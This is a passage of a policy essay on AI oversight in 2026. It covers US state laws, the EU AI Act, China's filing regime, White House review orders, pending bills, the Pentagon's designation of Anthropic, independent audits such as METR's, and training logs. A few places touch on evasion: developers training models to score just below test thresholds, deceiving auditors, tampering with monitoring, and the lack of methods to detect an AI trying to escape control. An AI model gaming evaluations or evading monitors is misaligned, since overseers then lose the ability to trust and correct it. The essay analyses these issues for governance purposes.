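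The legal safeguards would have helped most in June 2026, when one company received an unpublished letter, but a court might well have needed more than 18 days to reach a decision. The safeguards also depend on officials obeying them, as Clipper's rules for releasing keys did. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system for AI, lists abuse by the state among the dangers of its plan. Its safeguards include oversight boards and sunset clauses. Under a sunset clause, powers expire unless lawmakers renew them, so nobody has to win a lawsuit to end them.

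### What to look for in an AI system

The encryption record supports the claim that an oversight system becomes dangerous when it has certain features, but not the broader claim that checking AI developers is dangerous in general. The table lists the features that caused harm or, in the case of escrow, probably would have.

| Harmful feature | Where it appeared in encryption | What to look for in AI oversight |
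|---|---|---|
| One secret opens many systems | Escrow keys; the signing keys of any trusted certificate authority | Central copies of weights or logs; a single key that all chips obey |
| Access works without the knowledge of the people affected | The tapping program in Vodafone Greece's switches | Remote access that the developer cannot detect or record |
| The weakness is part of everyone's product | Export-grade encryption, still exploitable in 2015 | Changes to chips or models, as opposed to inspections of them |
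| Officials can refuse for unrelated reasons at little cost | Export licences for software | Secret orders, no deadline for a decision, no quick appeal |
| The operator controls the only record of what happened | DigiNotar's logs, which the intruder altered | An overseer that keeps its own logs and need not report a breach |

An auditor who works at the developer's offices, takes no copies and publishes an opinion has none of these features. People may still object that the audit is expensive or that the developer chose a friendly auditor, but those objections don't come from the history of encryption. If a law makes that auditor's approval a condition of release, the danger depends on whether the developer can go to another auditor or get a quick court ruling.

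## Government registers, testing and approval of models

American law does not yet require developers to get approval before releasing a model. In China they need approval in practice, and the European Union can order a model off its market after release. If officials don't respond, a developer can go ahead with a release in California but has to wait in China.

### State laws that require notice

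In 2023 OpenAI openly asked for licences for the most powerful models. The think tank CSIS writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that politics has since turned against strict regulation. It sees an emerging consensus on a milder requirement that developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

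California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which give the office information that the public doesn't have.

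The office does not have to approve anything, so a developer can release its model even if nobody there opens the file. If the developer breaks the law or its own published framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened its register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

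A register becomes a permit system when companies cannot lawfully operate without being listed and officials can refuse to list them or remove them. For now, New York's register mostly gives the state information about companies, because it does not require officials to assess a model before its release. A later legislature could add a power to refuse registration with a one-sentence amendment, and the state would already have a list of companies to apply it to.

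Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Officials in the other two states must rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below that threshold, but training it on twice as much data would put it above. At the hardware prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, a training run at the EU's threshold costs about $52 million, so the Act covers companies that California's law does not.

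The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because engineers plan training runs in advance, the notice can be due before the model exists. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission disagrees, the model goes on a public list, and the developer must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

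None of this delays a release. A developer that has notified the Commission can go ahead if it hears nothing back. The Commission has more power after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model, including its source code, either itself or through experts it appoints. It can then require the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

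A developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine. It also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. It could therefore plausibly abuse its power by timing a withdrawal order to a tariff dispute. Such an abuse would be fairly visible, though, because the Commission has to give reasons that a court can examine, and the order would apply only in the EU market.

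### Filing that works as a licence in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities from any provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not mention a licence for most services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, applies the requirement to public chatbots in general. A company files with the regulator's provincial office, which examines the documents, tests the model and passes the case to Beijing. The service can launch once the filing has gone through.

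A 2024 technical standard indicates what the officials look for. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also assemble at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The standard covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, but its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert state power, so an otherwise safe but politically candid model would fail.

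The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that a Hangzhou company's model had failed government testing on its first attempt. The reasons were unclear, so staff asked other companies what to change, and the model took months to pass. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that applications for AI features by Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba had stalled at the regulator, which people familiar with the matter blamed on tensions between China and the United States. Because the regulator had not refused the applications, Apple had no decision to appeal, and the regulator did not have to acknowledge any link between the delay and trade.

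The regulator does not usually refuse models. The more than 700 that Graylin and Rosenwasser counted by the end of 2025 average about 25 a month since the rules took effect. Most of the regulator's influence probably comes earlier, when developers choose training data and filter answers to avoid trouble. China's system is the clearest case so far of AI oversight that meets all three conditions for a worrying chokepoint: the regulator can stop a launch, it loses little from delay, and it can act for reasons unrelated to safety. However, the rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a Chinese company can develop a model for its own use, or offer it only to foreigners, without filing.

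### The voluntary American review

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), formally forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, as Defense One (2026) reported. The order asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline.

The review begins with a classified test of AI models. The White House science office, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others had 60 days to set it up, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA consults them and decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners",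 such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

A developer that declines review breaks no law, and the order does not let the government block a release. In practice, though, the right to ignore the reviewers gives developers little freedom, because they have other reasons to wait for an answer. They sell to the government and need its goodwill on export controls, and by the end of June it had held back the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

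In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the final decision on which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. The group proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, assess the models first. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and many of their staff already work on classified projects. The agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would add a second opinion without moving power away from them.

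The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, so officials can influence which bank or power company gets a new model weeks before its competitors, and which developer may have to wait. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a company does. This simple fix would not reveal anything about the classified tests.

### A framework that only some companies have read

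The administration finished its testing framework on 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

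The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while others don't know what is expected of them. Suppose two companies plan to release similar models in October. The larger one has read the framework, so it runs the expected checks during training, prepares the files reviewers will want, and schedules its launch to leave 30 days for review. The smaller one learns in late September that it should have kept different records. Even if the reviewers treat both models identically, the smaller company launches later and pays for another month of staff and chips without the income it expected. Open-source developers also cannot take back published weights if the NSA later decides that the model was covered.

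The government's argument for secrecy rests on national security. The order made the benchmarking classified from the start, which is understandable because the tests measure how well a model can attack computers. If the questions were public, foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the NSA, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Showing a draft to the companies that build the strongest models is also a sensible way to find out whether it would work.

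These reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the review procedure. A developer needs to know how long a review lasts, what it must hand over, who makes the decision and how to request another review. Attackers would gain little from this information. The government could publish the procedure and keep the tests classified. The smaller company in the example would then at least have known what records to keep.

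On 29 September the White House issued a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and announced a nonbinding accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

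The accord gives nobody the power to stop a company's models if the company misses these dates. The government's response would be hard to predict, which is a weakness of governing by agreement. A statute would set out the worst consequences the company could face.

### Who could block a model under the pending bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in the Senate in September 2025, would have barred advanced AI systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met federal safety criteria, under a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A year later, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,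 2026).

As of December 2026, Congress has three main AI bills before it, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in when the government could act and what it would have to prove.

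**The FRONTIER Act** would let a developer release a model unless the government objects. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the first version on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

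The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains in detail how the July version would allow a model to be blocked. Large developers would register with an Under Secretary of Commerce, who could refine the rules but would not approve models. The largest would also hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could stop the model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high threshold for catastrophe: a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

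The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Without a renewal, the two orders back to back could last 135 days, more than seven times as long as the 18 days for which the Commerce Department kept its June order against Anthropic in force. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

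The developer would get an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the circuit court. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. If officials did nothing, the order would lapse, whereas in a system that requires prior approval, an unanswered application can block a developer indefinitely.

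The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the clause covers only restrictions made on those grounds, an official could avoid the hearing by using a law with a different purpose. The clause would not clearly have prevented the June order, which rested on export controls.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (announcement via Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do much of the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That fairly describes what happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the June order still forbids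 agencies from requiring a licence.

Under an approval rule, any delay hurts the developer. American administrative law normally lets an applicant sue over an arbitrary refusal or ask a court to compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But courts are patient with busy agencies, and a delay can last many months before a court finds it unreasonable. A firm deadline, after which the model counts as approved, would protect the developer much better than a right to sue. But an understaffed office might then let a dangerous model through without reviewing it, so supporters of licensing have a good reason to oppose such a deadline.

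**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only current bill with a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public, or even the company's own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

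That is much more power than a veto over a finished product. An embedded evaluator would see the model months before any competitor or customer, and CAISI could slow one company's research while a rival's continued. The sponsors say the emergency power has a narrower purpose, to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and they promise due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Their outline leaves the details of that process to the final text, and Beyer says they are still seeking advice on that text.

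Those details are urgent because the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For most of that time, the government could stop a model before it had standards that developers could follow to avoid being stopped.

The testing office's budget will matter as much as the appeal rules. In its analysis of OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that a testing requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. If the office can test ten models a year and developers submit fifteen, then after two years ten models are waiting and a new applicant faces a one-year delay. Under a fail-open rule, models still waiting for a test can be released to the public untested. Under a fail-closed rule, the office would be blocking ten models without having found anything wrong with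 them, and whoever decides the order of the queue would be very powerful.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon can act against a supplier without any AI law by designating it a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant to keep military systems free of products that an adversary could sabotage or tamper with. The Pentagon gave Anthropic this label after the two failed to agree on terms of use.

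Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Before the designation, this was an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller, and either could have walked away. The designation went further than a refusal to buy, because it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon.

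The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument has some force, because a developer that objected to a military operation could disrupt it by retraining the model, changing its instructions or cutting off access. Officials can also argue that elected governments should decide how to use the armed forces, within the law, and that a company should not set military policy through its terms of service.

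Anthropic argues that the government punished it for what it had said. The security argument applies to any company that supplies a model and keeps updating it, whatever terms it asks for, so it doesn't explain well why a dispute about terms should end in a designation. A label designed for hidden sabotage also fits poorly on a company that states its restrictions openly before signing a contract. If the Pentagon only needed a supplier without conditions, it could have bought from another company.

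Courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

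Because the two designations rested on different laws, a ruling on one does not cancel the other, and Anthropic has to defeat both. So far, officials have been able to use a security power as leverage in a contract dispute, and the designation has survived months of litigation by a company that can afford very good lawyers. Their leverage is limited, since Anthropic can still sell to everyone outside defence work. But a smaller developer that depended on government contracts would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms without the public ever hearing about it.

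### The case for one accountable regulator

The events of 2026 give supporters of a single regulator a strong argument. Within a few months, the Commerce Department used export controls against a developer, the NSA gained the authority to decide which models deserve review, the White House negotiated over model releases, and the Pentagon used procurement law. Each had its own powers and kept its own secrets, so developers and voters had difficulty working out who had made a decision, which a developer had to do before it could try to get one reversed. If one regulator acted under one statute and published its reasons, developers would know which agency to sue, and Congress could question that agency about its decisions.

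Dividing power among several agencies helps only if they have to act together to block a release. If each can block one alone, every added agency adds a veto. Suppose a developer needs permission from five independent offices, and each has a 5 percent chance of blocking a harmless model by mistake or for political reasons. The chance that all five approve it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the chance of a wrongful block is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single office. Five offices would also catch more dangerous models, but there are ways to do that with fewer wrongful blocks, such as letting the other four give advice.

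Few people know how to test frontier models. One well-funded government laboratory can keep them, while fifty state offices would compete for them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Londono (2026) also argues for a single federal statute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He says a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal framework must override it. Several draft bills in 2026 adopted this position at least in part. One of them, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

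Many safety advocates want strong federal rules that don't override state law. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states go further, so that weak federal standards could not replace strong state ones. Their worry is reasonable, because a single regulator can abuse its power over developers or be captured by them, and then no other authority is left to act.

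Much of this disagreement disappears if the power to get information about a model is separate from the power to stop it. Current laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require approval before a model is released, so keeping them adds paperwork but does not let those states block a release. Different deadlines for incident reports are a nuisance, but a developer can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest. A single federal office could hold the only power to stop a model while the states kept their right to be told about it. A state attorney general could then raise the alarm if the federal office ignored a danger.

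Congress would put this power in one place only if it also closed the other routes. If it created a new regulator but left export controls and supply-chain designations as they are, developers would have to satisfy one more office, and officials could choose from one more law. The exclusivity clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to prevent this. To work, it would have to cover any order that in practice stops a model's release or use, whatever reason the official gives. The government would resist giving up so much, partly with good reason, since it may one day need to keep a model from a hostile army even though no catastrophe is imminent yet.

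## Independent auditors and who decides which ones count

Illinois will rely on private auditors from 2028, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would too. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under government supervision, partly to keep any single institution from controlling AI oversight. But private auditing spreads power only if a developer can turn to another qualified auditor when the first is busy, mistaken or hostile. Few organisations can do the work today, and someone will have to decide which of them qualify.

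### From contract to published opinion

In the process Brundage and colleagues propose, the developer and a lead auditor first sign a contract that sets the scope of the audit and what the auditor may see. The lead auditor brings in specialists where needed, for instance in biological weapons. Ideally, the team writes down before testing what would count as a good result, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. It then tests the models, reads internal documents and interviews staff to find out whether they follow the company's written policies. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer.

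The developer can correct factual errors in the draft report, and its objections go on the record. Its board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

The value of an auditor's opinion depends on how much the auditor could see, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
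|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything deliberately hidden | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal outputs; samples of logs; compute records; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
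| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with enough investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Until then, audits can catch carelessness, but a developer that tried to deceive its auditor would have a good chance of succeeding.

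They also want an audit opinion to lapse when the developer makes an important change to the system. This is sensible, because an opinion on the old version may be wrong about the new one. But if a law required developers to have a valid opinion, they would need the auditor's approval again for every important change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Developers currently have most of the power. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits.

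In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for about eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

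Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers need the rest of the evidence to judge how reliable the estimate is.

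METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement let METR disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

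Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival would want to copy exactly the methods that speed up research. But the redactions also protected the company from scrutiny on a question where its public and private statements differed. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. In the confidential version, Anthropic conceded that it might already have done so, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concluded that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

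METR was not a chokepoint, because it could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing anything. Anthropic could refuse, with little consequence beyond some criticism. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

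METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Reports can also be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals it notes.

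Developers have some reason to limit what auditors take away. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Few auditors and few clients

If a law required an auditor's approval before release, the balance of power would change, and the shortage of auditors would matter much more. METR's assessment of one question at one company took roughly 27 person-weeks. That is a modest amount of labour, but few people have the expertise, and many of those who do hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts.

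The small number of developers also makes financial independence difficult. In other industries, it is a common warning sign when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from five frontier developers would get 20 percent from each. It could reduce that share by taking other work, but consulting for AI companies would create a new conflict of interest.

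METR relies on outside funding and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. The industry may provide much larger sums. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a finding that made its customers nervous about AI could hurt its main business. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Under its own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

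An accrediting body could become a more serious chokepoint than any auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that sets standards, inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. If every release needed an accredited auditor's approval, this body could delay a developer it had never examined by suspending that developer's auditor. It would also have little basis for judging auditors at first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without agreed tests of competence, an accreditor might choose auditors it already knows.

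### How official status protected the rating agencies

American financial regulators had this problem with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by "nationally recognized" agencies. Its staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. For decades the SEC adopted no formal criteria for recognition, and its staff looked mainly at whether investors already relied on an agency's ratings. It was hard for a new agency to gain that reliance while its ratings had no official use. The staff recognised four more agencies by the early 1990s, but mergers had cut the total back to three by 2000.

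Congress opened the system in 2006 by creating a registration process that gave the SEC 90 days to approve an application or begin proceedings to deny it. The number of recognised agencies rose to about ten, but the original three still account for around 95 percent of outstanding ratings. All three survived the financial crisis, and Moody's kept its recognition even though it eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official American inquiry.

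The three agencies already led the market when they gained official status in 1975, partly because investors find it convenient to compare bonds on a few familiar scales. Official status then made them harder to replace, and opening the list three decades later barely reduced their share. No AI auditor has a comparable lead yet, so open criteria would probably do more good in the first accreditation law than in a later reform.

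### Too few accounting firms to lose one

Large-company accounting became concentrated mainly through mergers, which reduced the number of leading international firms from eight in the 1980s to five by 1998. In March 2002 American prosecutors charged one of the five, Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

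By 2006 the remaining four firms audited 98 percent of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Regulators became wary of losing another firm. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they accepted $456 million and promises of reform instead of taking it to trial.

An AI regulator with three accredited auditors would be in a similar position. If each did a third of the work, suspending one would leave each of the others with 50 percent more work, and some developers might have to postpone releases. The regulator would be tempted to tolerate a bad auditor, especially if the developers complained.

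A few firms dominate financial auditing, but companies choose and pay their auditors. The best-known failures, such as Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, involved auditors who missed or tolerated fraud rather than bullied their clients. AI auditors paid by developers are therefore more likely to be too lenient than to block a release for improper reasons. That could change if a law let them block releases and left developers with no alternative auditor.

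### Choosing and paying auditors

Assigning auditors at random is one way to stop developers from picking lenient ones. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much random assignment contributed by itself. Pollution measurements are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is safe.

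A lottery can also assign a hostile auditor. Suppose two of eight auditors are too lenient and two are hostile to the developer. A developer that can choose will pick a lenient one, while a lottery gives it one only 25 percent of the time. If two different auditors must both approve, the chance that both are lenient falls to under 4 percent, but the chance that at least one is hostile rises from 25 to 46 percent. The public can still get a second view if both auditors publish opinions and neither can block the release.

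With pooled fees, all developers would pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so an auditor wouldn't lose income for displeasing a developer. Whoever runs the fund could still punish a troublesome auditor by cutting its fees, so a law should fix the formula for setting them. Rotation limits the familiarity that grows when an auditor and a developer work together for years. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years, while American rules require only a new lead partner after five. For AI, frequent rotation would conflict with the multiyear engagements of level 3. With only three auditors, it might also leave a developer no real choice, because if one has to step down and another consults for the developer, only one remains.

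Open accreditation would enlarge the pool of auditors by admitting any firm that met published criteria. The accreditor would have to decide by a deadline, give written reasons and allow appeals. Small specialists could qualify for one subject, such as biosecurity, and work under a lead auditor. But a larger pool would give developers more chances to find a lenient auditor, so open accreditation works best when a lottery assigns auditors. Without open accreditation, the accreditor would still control which auditors were in the lottery.

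Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves and leave the rest to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the checks, gathering evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors do this work and officials assess only the auditors. Public bodies generally did more where the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors handle governance and security audits and tests that don't need such access. They suggest funding this with both public money and industry fees.

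This division would keep officials out of much of a developer's business but give them access to its most valuable secrets. It would also need many staff, potentially hundreds in the United States or the EU, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts. Stein and colleagues describe who does what in each industry but do not measure which arrangement works best.

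None of these remedies would have changed what the public could read about Anthropic, because a randomly chosen auditor paid from a common fund would have faced the same redactions. The developer's control over evidence needs a separate remedy, such as a legal right of access for auditors and an independent arbitrator for redaction disputes, which Brundage and colleagues propose. An arbitrator who had seen all the evidence could have let Anthropic keep its research methods secret while ordering it to release some of the figures behind METR's estimate.

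## Training logs and who can check them

An auditor who reads a company's internal records usually has to assume they are accurate. A training log allows a stricter check, because someone else can repeat part of the training and see whether the result matches. But repeating it requires the company's data, code and weights, so the check can expose the company's most valuable secrets. Whoever can carry it out gains some power over the company.

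### What a log contains

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the basic contents: the data and code the developer used, the versions of the supporting software, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the output files. It also includes settings such as the random seed, a number that software uses to generate the "random" choices in a run.

For someone else to repeat the training, the log must also include the exact order of the data and the saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, which take up a lot of storage. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, so one copy takes about 810 gigabytes and 1,000 copies take about 810 terabytes. A checker also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that most training methods keep for every weight, which these figures don't include.

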